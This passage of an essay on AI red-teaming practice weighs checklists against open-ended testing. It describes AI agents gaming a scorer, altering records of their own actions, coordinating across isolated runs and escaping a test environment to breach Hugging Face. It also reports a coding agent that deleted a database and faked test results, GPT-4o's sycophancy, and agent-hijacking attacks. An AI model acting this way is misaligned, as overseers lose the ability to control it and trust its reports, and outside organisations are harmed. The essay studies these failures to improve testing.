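| To people's autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

The percentages are the share of attacks that succeeded. Broad instructions did best for two of the three kinds of harm and specific instructions did best for the third, so these results don't support a general rule about how detailed a checklist should be. Most of the differences are only a few percentage points.

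Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five target models, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time and specific ones 5.3 per cent. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggered the model's refusals, while vaguer attacks got past them. If developers defend most strongly against well-known dangers, a tester who follows a published list closely will spend much of their time testing the strongest defences. Those defences still need checking, but a low success rate against them is little evidence of how the model handles other attacks.

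Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included worked examples, against 14.4 per cent when they did not. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined harm, at 15.1 per cent against 18.7 per cent. Both comparisons are weaker evidence than the one for detail, because these features came with the five original sets of instructions, which differed in many other ways.

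Success rates also don't measure variety. An attacker that copied one good example a hundred times could score very well while finding only one flaw, a risk that research on design fixation would suggest. Feffer and colleagues didn't count distinct or unlisted failures, so their experiment shows that wording changes how often attacks succeed but doesn't show whether a taxonomy narrows what the attacker finds. They also say that simulations are no substitute for research with people.

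A first trial with people needn't cost much. Collecting 4,000 conversations would cost $6,000 to $7,600 at the rate Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers ($7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations), before the cost of sorting the results. All the workers could get the same instructions, with a taxonomy added for half of them. By the same calculation as for penetration testing, the group without the taxonomy would need about 47 unlisted findings, or one in every 43 of its conversations, for the trial to have a good chance of detecting that the taxonomy halved such findings.

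The real trial would have to be somewhat larger, because several findings by one person aren't independent. The organisers should also limit how many conversations each worker can have, or 50 prolific people could decide the result.

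## Failures that planned tests missed, and known ones left unchecked

Until someone runs such a trial, failures that got past planned tests are some of the only evidence of what lists leave out in practice. For each case, it helps to know whether anyone had listed that class of failure beforehand, whether testers checked for it, and who eventually noticed it. A case supports the worry about narrowing if nobody had listed the class, but if it was listed and nobody checked for it, the case is a reason to follow lists more carefully.

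### Old and new attacks on the same agent

In agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection, an AI agent carries out instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared old and new hijacking attacks on a single model.

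The staff used AgentDojo, a public test suite that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario the agent has an ordinary task, and the hostile text is meant to make it do something harmful instead. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that resisted AgentDojo's attacks best.

The strongest attack already in the suite succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then devised new attacks specifically for this model, the strongest of which succeeded 81 per cent of the time. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured them on the others, so a high score couldn't come from tuning an attack to the tasks it was scored on. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

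A company that ran only the old attacks would have thought this agent fairly safe. Its test cases were outdated, even though they covered the right category. Prompt injection was already the first entry in OWASP's 2025 list, and both sets of attacks belong under it, so a team using either set would have the same category coverage. A team can fix outdated test cases by adding new attacks in the same class, but to cover an unlisted class, someone has to think of it and add a heading.

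The result isn't direct evidence of narrowing either. CAISI didn't test whether red-teamers who had never seen the old attacks would invent better ones, and the new attacks had the advantage of targeting one model's weaknesses. The experiment does support the suspicion that developers defend best against attacks they already know. The upgraded Sonnet was much more resistant to previously tested attacks than its predecessor, but that improvement was a poor predictor of its resistance to new ones.

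CAISI also found a gap that was closer to a missing class of attack. AgentDojo had no scenarios in which the hijacked agent ran a hostile program, stole a user's data in bulk or sent personalised phishing emails. The staff added all three, and the agent often complied. These are common concerns in computer security, and MITRE's ATLAS already lists data theft among attackers' aims. Someone could have found at least part of the gap simply by comparing the test suite with a second list such as ATLAS.

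Planned tests can also miss a failure when testers try each attack only once. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57 per cent on one attempt and 80 per cent over 25 attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25, so some tasks must have resisted repeated attempts. For example, the average would be 80 per cent if attacks eventually succeeded on four tasks and never on the fifth.

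Nobody seems to have repeated this exact comparison on a newer model. A year later CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models remained more vulnerable than leading American ones, but that report compared models rather than old and new attacks. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* describes a competition to attack AI agents. To keep its tests from becoming outdated, the company plans to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and keeps part of the data private.

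Gray Swan published 95 attacks that worked on a version of Qwen, an open model, but on none of the closed models in the competition. The company chose them because they were safe to release, so they don't indicate how often attacks carry over from one model to another. But a team that used them to test one of those closed models would find no failures and learn very little about its safety.

Old attacks are still worth running, because the best of them succeeded 11 per cent of the time and a real attacker could try it again.

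### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, too agreeable. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The company published two accounts of what had happened. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much emphasis on short-term user feedback and didn't mention what testers had thought. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which appeared on May 2, described the company's checks before a release:

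- automated tests of maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness
- safety tests, mostly about harm that a malicious user could do directly, with some on subjects such as suicide and health
- hands-on sessions with internal experts, which staff called "vibe checks"
- A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with other users'

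OpenAI also used red-teaming, but for its most advanced models and for risky new products.

None of OpenAI's release tests specifically measured sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, even though the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Gary McGraw wanted testers to work from requirements, and a tester who went through the Model Spec line by line would have reached the passage on sycophancy.

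Some experts in the hands-on sessions said the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good results from the automated tests and users, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The experts, working without a script, noticed something that the planned tests missed, but it is unclear how much this favors open-ended testing. "Slightly off" could describe almost any change of personality, and if the experts felt uneasy about most updates, including harmless ones, their unease about this one was weak evidence. OpenAI would need to count the false alarms as well to judge how good the experts' instincts were.

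The favourable user tests weren't much of an independent check. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and the A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, much as two teams using the same checklist will tend to agree.

OpenAI also thought the problem might have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The TENEX password flaw was similar, because a tester who checked each part separately would have passed them all.

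After the withdrawal, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user tests looked good. An extra test alone might not have been enough. The company already tested for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but it had mostly used those results to track progress, not to stop a launch.

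### Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to break into test software through a particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. Agents escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

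Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

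Many of these agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), listed five things she had been wrong about:

- how many agents took part
- how much they communicated
- what they wanted, which was information about the scorer and not the answers to their tasks
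- how willing they were to risk failing their own tasks to help the others
- how hard they tried to alter the records of what they had done

METR found altered records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and all the alterations were small in scale. The percentage is approximate because METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and warned that these agents were often unreliable.

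OpenAI's staff had already seen parts of the pattern. Cotra was looking at the incident from outside the company, so her surprise doesn't show what OpenAI could have known.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still using a message board in late June |
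| June 27 | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of a shared software store | OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the known flaws and resumed its hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
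| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to evidence that its agents were involved | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

About six weeks before the intrusion, OpenAI's staff had therefore seen agents communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response, and that the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't understood the significance of the message board in early July. METR mostly examined events from July 7 onwards, so the account of the earlier signs comes from OpenAI alone.

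In both OpenAI cases, somebody noticed something that the planned tests didn't measure, and the company carried on. This is a different problem from testers noticing only what is on their list. ExploitGym scored agents on whether they completed hacking tasks, not on behavior such as leaving notes for other agents. A fixed set of measures may limit what managers act on, even when their staff notice more.

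### Whether anyone had listed the behaviour

Seven months before the incident, OWASP published its separate list for autonomous agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The tenth entry is "Rogue Agents", which the list associates with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". A longer OWASP catalogue of threats to agents, public by April 2026, was more specific and defined "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors" to include harmful strategies that agents develop without malicious input from anybody.

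On a generous reading, OWASP had listed the whole incident, because almost any misconduct by an AI agent fits under "Rogue Agents" once it has happened. A fairer question is whether a tester working from an entry before the incident would have run a test that could reveal the behaviour.

| Behaviour in July 2026 | Closest entry in OWASP's longer catalogue | Would it have led to a suitable test? |
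|---|---|---|
| Trying to cheat the scorer, with no outside attacker | Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors | Probably, because its examples include agents that break rules to reach a goal |
| Coordinating with agents in other runs | Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | Doubtful, because the entry is about malicious or compromised agents |
| Altering records of their own actions | Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors, and Repudiation & Untraceability | Perhaps, but the examples of tampering with records involve a human attacker |
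| Risking their own tasks to help the group | None | No |

The catalogue also has a series of questions to direct readers to the threats relevant to their system. One is whether the system relies on several interacting agents. An evaluator preparing to run ExploitGym could reasonably have answered no, since OpenAI meant every agent to work alone, and then skipped the section on groups of agents.

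A list could plausibly narrow a search this way, because a question about how a system is supposed to work will steer testers away from failures in which it works differently. But the evaluator here is hypothetical, and the people who ran ExploitGym may never have used OWASP's catalogue.

Security vendors' summaries of the ten-item list came closer. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* mentions that rogue agents may "collude", though it too is referring to compromised or malicious agents. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, which was online by May 2026, lists both collusion and reward hacking, where an agent games the measure of its success. Together, those two items summarize what happened in July well, but a tester would still have had to work out that agents in separate test runs might find a way to communicate.

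Lists of this kind also tend to describe incidents that have already happened. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say they wrote their entries in response to past failures, and their example of a rogue agent is a Replit coding agent. According to OWASP's catalogue, it deleted a real database and then produced false test results to hide the deletion. That example prepares a tester for one agent covering up a mistake, but not really for several hundred agents dividing up the work.

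OpenAI's own staff had found the message board by the end of June, so the company didn't need a published list to add a check for whether agents in different runs could communicate. The wording of that check would still have mattered. On July 5 and 6 OpenAI restricted what agents could do in the shared software store, but on July 8 agents found another way to leave messages there. As with the hijacking attacks, a test for the old method would have missed the new one, even though this kind of failure was already known.

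### Familiar faults left in place

Some of the faults in the July incident were familiar problems, of the kind that routine checks for shared logins, exposed credentials and missing security updates are designed to catch. Until early July, OpenAI gave agents in many runs the same login for the software store, which let them leave notes for one another. On Hugging Face, an agent found the credentials of 14 users in a public dataset. On July 19, agents gained further control of OpenAI's own systems through a recent but publicly known flaw in the operating system, although OpenAI treats this as separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

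Fixing them might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs before July 8, but the intrusion still happened because agents found flaws in the software store that nobody had known about, so no list of known flaws could have included them. Fewer exposed credentials would have made the attack on Hugging Face harder, but it's difficult to say how much when hundreds of agents were looking for a way in.

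Two other ordinary precautions might have helped more. One is to check that every task in a test is possible, since METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. METR notes that this isn't always easy to check for hacking tasks. The other is to keep the usual monitoring on. The agents were running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, which OpenAI believes would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That belief deserves some caution because the company was judging its own safeguards after the fact.

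Anthropic's incidents are a better argument for routine checks. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, 2026). Ikeda (2026), in *AI Agents Turn to Hacking and Deception in AISI Security Tests*, compares these incidents with the one at Hugging Face and argues that the agents in both cases were doggedly pursuing their assigned testing goal.

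Whether a routine check would have prevented the breaches depends on what was misconfigured. If the agents had internet access that the evaluators didn't know about, somebody could have discovered it in a few minutes by trying to reach an outside address before each run. If the instructions pointed the agents at a real organisation by mistake, somebody could have compared the targets with the agreed scope, as penetration testers routinely do. Neither check would have required anyone to foresee a new kind of AI behaviour. Checklists are good for getting people to repeat dull steps like these every time, even when they feel sure that the environment is closed, as the people running these tests probably did.

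A check would have helped less if the plan itself had been wrong and the evaluators had configured the environment to match it, because they would have ticked the item and gone ahead.

### Hindsight and the missing successes

| Case | Had anyone listed the class? | Did testers check for it? | Who noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking, 2025 | Yes, as prompt injection | Yes, but with old attacks | Government red-teamers |
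| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Yes, in OpenAI's Model Spec | Not specifically | Some expert testers, vaguely; OpenAI after release, partly from user feedback |
| Cheating by agents at OpenAI, 2026 | Yes, in broad terms | ExploitGym measured hacking ability instead | OpenAI's staff in part; METR and Redwood Research in more detail |
| Coordination between separate agents at OpenAI, 2026 | Only loosely | ExploitGym measured hacking ability instead | OpenAI's staff from May, though Hugging Face was first to disclose the intrusion |
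| Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations, 2026 | Yes, as ordinary configuration errors | Apparently not well enough | Anthropic disclosed them |

In the recorded cases, testers more often failed to check properly for a known class of failure than encountered one nobody had thought of. But the record is badly skewed, because companies and journalists write about dramatic failures, while hardly anyone reports the faults that checklists catch before release. If checklists caught 99 out of 100 failures and the other one caused an incident, the public record would include only the one they missed.

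The same bias makes open-ended testing look better than it is. People remember the GPT-4o experts' unease because it turned out to be justified, but they have forgotten the hunches that led nowhere.

Whether a failure counts as already listed also depends on who picks the heading. The July incident looks foreseen under "Rogue Agents" but new under "agents in separate runs form a group and help one another cheat". Anyone who fills in that column after reading about the incident already knows which words to look for. To avoid this, researchers could ask testers to write down now, from a current list, exactly which tests they would run. After the next incident, someone else could judge whether any of those tests would have revealed it.

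None of these cases includes a similar team that worked without the list, so none shows that a list caused the miss. The closest comparison is the experts who tried GPT-4o by hand, without a script. They didn't name the problem either, partly because some of them were thinking about tone.

A failure can also be missing from both a list and the tests because the people responsible for them didn't think it important enough. OpenAI knew about sycophancy and had written that it didn't want it, but hadn't yet made avoiding it a condition of release. Testing without lists wouldn't have changed the company's priorities.

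## How working red teams combine lists with open-ended testing

A red team can work through a list and explore freely in the same week. Official guidance tends to recommend both, but in differing orders. Two interview studies describe where testers get their ideas, although neither was designed to examine whether lists help or hinder them.

### Where attackers' ideas come from

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers approached the most active people in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The group included security researchers, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some belonged to professional red teams, but most attacked models in their own time.

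Much of what the participants described was improvised. They wondered whether a model would do something, then spent an hour or two on trial and error. They relied on intuition from past attempts and took ideas from one another on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack. One participant thought the whole scene might be a dozen active people on Twitter, who would "mess around with the same idea over and over". Testers without a checklist can still search narrowly if they all read the same posts, and a published list might have given this group some variety.

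Two participants described something closer to working from a list. A professional red-teamer's group began with an academic framework, but for its next systems it went "back to square one" and did what Twitter users were doing. The framework apparently suited models that output a number, and the new ones produced text. The red-teamer was therefore criticizing an outdated framework more than lists in general. The other participant used a grid to see where a model was most likely to fail, with 10 to 20 ways of attacking on one side and attributes such as race, gender and age on the other. With 20 attacks and the seven attributes this person named, the grid would have 140 combinations, and few people would think of them all unaided.

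Another participant said that much of the difficulty was knowing what to attempt, and that with an actual goal, "I'm full of ideas". A list of harms could be more useful to such a person than a list of attacks, because it gives them a goal and lets them choose the method.

Inie and colleagues also found that specific techniques went out of date sooner than broad strategies. One participant suspected that prompt injection had lasted only from early to late 2022, because the classic version didn't seem to work on Anthropic's model. OWASP still ranked prompt injection first in 2026. A team that had crossed prompt injection off its list when one form stopped working would have made a serious mistake.

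Most participants kept no structured record of their prompts or the results, and many thought they should. This limits what a team can learn from open-ended testing, because failures that people forget can't be added to a checklist.

These interviews are nearly four years old, and models were very easy to break then. One professional couldn't think of a time when his team had failed. Intuition may work less well against models that developers have trained to resist familiar attacks. The researchers also recruited people who shared their attacks publicly, and these people may enjoy improvising more than the average red-team employee.

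### Categories that testers inherit

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had made or reused collections of attacks for testing language models. Fifteen were PhD students, only three worked in industry, and all had a background in computer science. The interviewees' work is more like writing a checklist than testing a product before launch.

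Twenty of the practitioners saw red-teaming as exploring an enormous space of possible prompts. But those who reused somebody else's dataset usually adopted its categories of harm too, and rarely questioned them. One considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category of a published taxonomy. Many coverage scores rely on the same circular reasoning. Another noticed that a dataset of more than 100 harmful actions was mostly the same actions reworded.

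Some interviewees thought categories could help. One said that good definitions of new categories might guide the search. Another had a language model write attacks for specific risk categories to cover more topics. He also added attacks written by people, which he found more nuanced.

One interviewee set 22 categories before testing, while another grouped real users' conversations into six kinds of risk afterwards. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues think categories set in advance may miss unexpected harms, but those drawn up afterwards are more subjective and less consistent. This is a reasonable inference from the interviews, but the researchers didn't measure either effect. A team could check the consistency of its own categories in an afternoon by having two people group the same conversations separately.

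A list can also hide a failure after a tester has found it. One interviewee ran responses through a safety classifier, a program that sorts text into safe and unsafe, and kept only the prompts whose responses it labelled harmful. This would have discarded any response that was harmful in a way the classifier didn't recognise. Automated filtering is difficult to avoid in large exercises. Another interviewee had helped run a competition with more than 2 million conversations, far too many for people to read.

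Reading a random sample of the discarded conversations would help. But if reviewers read 1,000 of 2 million and found no unlisted failures, the rest could still plausibly contain as many as 6,000.

The interviews also showed that 19 of the 22 researchers had worked only on single exchanges, where the tester sends one message and judges the reply. Such tests can miss a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request at first but complies after several innocent-looking messages. A list of harms won't prompt testers to try longer conversations unless it also specifies different kinds of interaction, and freedom to explore evidently hadn't led most of these researchers to try them either.

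### Whether to explore before running known attacks

Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends starting with open-ended testing, in which testers explore and record any problematic content without instructions to look for particular harms. The team then lists the harms they found, with definitions and examples, and gives the list to testers as a guideline for later rounds. Testers keep looking for new harms, which the team adds to the list. Microsoft also recommends an initial round of manual testing before any systematic measurement, because the results help the team decide what to measure.

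*Planning AI red teaming*, a Microsoft training unit, instead has the team first draw up a list of harms through consultation and then extend it with open-ended testing. The unit's stated reason is that creative testers often find harms that company policies and regulations didn't anticipate. Both documents treat the list as unfinished, but they differ on whether testers should start with one. The difference may be smaller in practice, since an experienced tester who starts without the team's list has probably read OWASP's.

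Japan's AI Safety Institute recommends running known attacks first. Automated tools try a large number of attacks, collected from blogs, research papers and other sources, to see which kinds work. Experts check the apparent successes by hand, because the tools report many false ones. They then adapt the attacks to the particular system and test all of it, including the software around the model. The institute calls the prepared attacks "only a starting point" and wants testers to change their plans if they find a new weakness.

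Automation appeals to organisations with many products to test. Microsoft built PyRIT, an open-source framework for automating attacks, after the growing number of AI products made it impractical to red-team entirely by hand.

The psychology experiments give some support to exploring first, since a list can influence which possibilities people consider. Under Japan's order, skilled people avoid routine work and learn early which defences are weak, but they could also stay on attacks that have already partly worked. Some evidence also supports exploring late, since the students who explored OpenMRS productively already knew the system, but nobody tested how they would have done at the start.

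Both organisations seem to base their advice on experience, not on a trial comparing the two orders. A team could get some of the benefit of each order by running the tools in the background while people explore, and withholding the results until they finish. It could also hold another open session near the end, when the testers understand the system better.

### Four ways of combining the methods

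| Method | Problem it should prevent | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Explore first, then check the list | The list shapes testers' first ideas, or they forget an obvious attack | Indirect evidence from psychology, and official advice |
| Give testers different classes | Everyone tries the same easy attacks | Experiments with people reading specifications |
| Reserve hours for work off the list | Listed items take up all the time | Indirect evidence from the fault-tree experiments; the number of hours is a judgement |
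| Record unlisted findings and revise the list | The team loses a discovery or files it under the wrong heading | Mostly judgement |

A team can use all four at once. Giving testers different classes has the best experimental support, at least when they also get procedures for finding faults. Microsoft suggests assigning people by expertise, such as having security specialists look for ways around a model's safeguards. It also suggests considering switching assignments between rounds to bring new perspectives to each harm and keep testers creative. That sounds sensible, but testers need time to learn each new assignment, and the specification experiments didn't test switching.

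Microsoft favours keeping records in a shared spreadsheet, partly so that testers can get ideas from one another's examples and avoid duplicates. This may reduce the variety of attacks they try, because people who see an example tend to reuse its features. If everyone reads the spreadsheet from the start, it could lead the whole team to imitate one person's attack. Testers could instead keep separate notes during a session and read the spreadsheet afterwards, though they would duplicate some work.

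Managers will probably reserve too few hours for open-ended testing, just as people underestimated "All Other Problems." There is no good evidence for a particular share, so a manager could begin with a quarter of the testing time and adjust it according to what the open sessions produce.

If a team only adds to its list, working through it will eventually take up the hours reserved for open-ended testing. Teams can control this by moving older attacks to automated tools. Dropping them altogether would be riskier, since a model that resists an attack today may not resist it after an update.

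Who does the open-ended testing also matters. Microsoft recommends including ordinary users who had no part in developing the product, alongside people with experience of attacking systems. At the invented bank described earlier, a customer might be more likely than a security specialist to notice that the assistant discourages complaints. None of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, although some thought it would help.

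The researchers criticise generic taxonomies, but they recommend building scenarios around particular communities and settings, such as teenagers who use a chatbot as a companion, rather than exploring without guidance. Such a scenario restricts the tester but may broaden the team's search, because a group of computer scientists might never have thought of it.

### Objections to open-ended hours

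Open-ended work is hard to audit. A manager can check whether someone has tested item seven on a list, but "explored for three hours" could describe excellent work or very little. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends placing a proxy, software that records every attack passing through it, between testers and the system, and taking screenshots when an attack succeeds. The proxy's record doesn't depend on testers keeping notes, which most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed did badly. It also includes failed attempts, so a reviewer can see what a tester tried as well as what worked.

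Logs can show that somebody worked and whether they spent the whole session on one trick, but neither logs nor a completed checklist can show that the person looked in the right places.

The objection that open-ended testing depends on skill is largely correct. The Japanese institute acknowledges that manual testing does, and participants in Inie's study said they had built up their intuition through experience. Lists reduce this dependence only partly, because testers still have to turn a heading into a working attack. For a team of beginners, though, a larger share of guided work is probably sensible, as the CheckList experiment suggests.

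AI agents may eventually make skill less of a constraint. The institute notes that these agents sometimes find attacks experts might not have considered, but that people need knowledge and skill to direct them well.

Deadlines are a harder problem because they could lead managers to cut open-ended work first. A manager who skips a listed test has to explain the gap in the report, but nobody will notice an idea that a tester never had. Neither interview study measured whether this happens, and most of the people interviewed weren't testing products to a launch date.

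Doing open-ended testing first partly protects it from late cuts to testing time, because those cuts then shorten the checklist work instead. That could leave familiar attacks untested, which may be worse. A safer rule is to set minimum hours for each before testing starts and require anyone who shortens either to record the decision. Managers could still cut the time, but the cut would be on record.

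### Monitoring the rate of unlisted findings

A team can monitor its balance of guided and open testing by comparing how many unlisted findings it makes per hour in each. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the bank's testers spend 200 hours on its assistant in one quarter, and the same people do both kinds of testing. Someone who doesn't know which session each finding came from then checks every finding against the list in use at the start of the quarter.

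| First quarter | Guided sessions | Open sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 150 | 50 |
| All findings | 60 | 20 |
| Unlisted findings | 3 | 6 |
| Unlisted findings per hour | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Guided and open sessions both produce 0.4 findings an hour, but open sessions produce unlisted findings six times as fast. If unlisted findings were equally likely in every hour, open sessions would produce six or more of the nine only about one time in 100. At these rates, moving 20 hours from guided to open work would add two unlisted findings and lose two listed ones. The bank should do that if the unlisted failures tend to be more serious. However, the rate in open sessions will probably fall as testers use up their best ideas.

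The gap measures narrowing only roughly. Testers in the open sessions have already seen the list, so if it still narrows their attention there, the comparison will understate the effect. But if the open sessions always come last, testers may do better in them because they know the assistant by then. Varying the order would reduce this second problem.

Suppose the bank adds headings for some of the new failures, and the next quarter's open sessions produce only two unlisted findings. The rate of unlisted findings has dropped from 0.12 to 0.04 an hour. The drop could mean that the list has improved or that the search has got worse. Sorting the new findings against both editions of the list helps to distinguish these explanations.

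| Open sessions, 50 hours per quarter | First quarter | Second quarter if the list improved | Second quarter if the search got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 20 | 19 | 8 |
| Unlisted under the old edition | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Unlisted under the new edition | – | 2 | 2 |

Off-list findings could fall from six to two because the list improved. Testers would still be finding six failures that the old edition lacked, but the new edition would cover four of them. The drop could also mean that testers are searching less well and finding fewer failures both on and off the list, perhaps because they are bored or keep repeating last quarter's attacks. The team might be able to tell which happened from the logs.

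Chance could also explain the difference, because a gap at least as large as six against two would occur about 29 per cent of the time even if the true rate hadn't changed. The bank should therefore combine results from several quarters before it changes its plans. Managers should also avoid rewarding people for unlisted findings, or testers will start describing ordinary failures as new ones.

Findings of every kind may also fall because the bank has repaired the assistant and there is less left to find. To check, a colleague could plant ten failures of unlisted kinds in a test copy, such as a hidden instruction to discourage complaints. If testers find seven in the open sessions, a low rate on the real assistant is fairly reassuring, but if they find only one, the bank probably needs different testers or more time. Even a good score would be weak evidence about failures that the colleague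 couldn't have imagined either.
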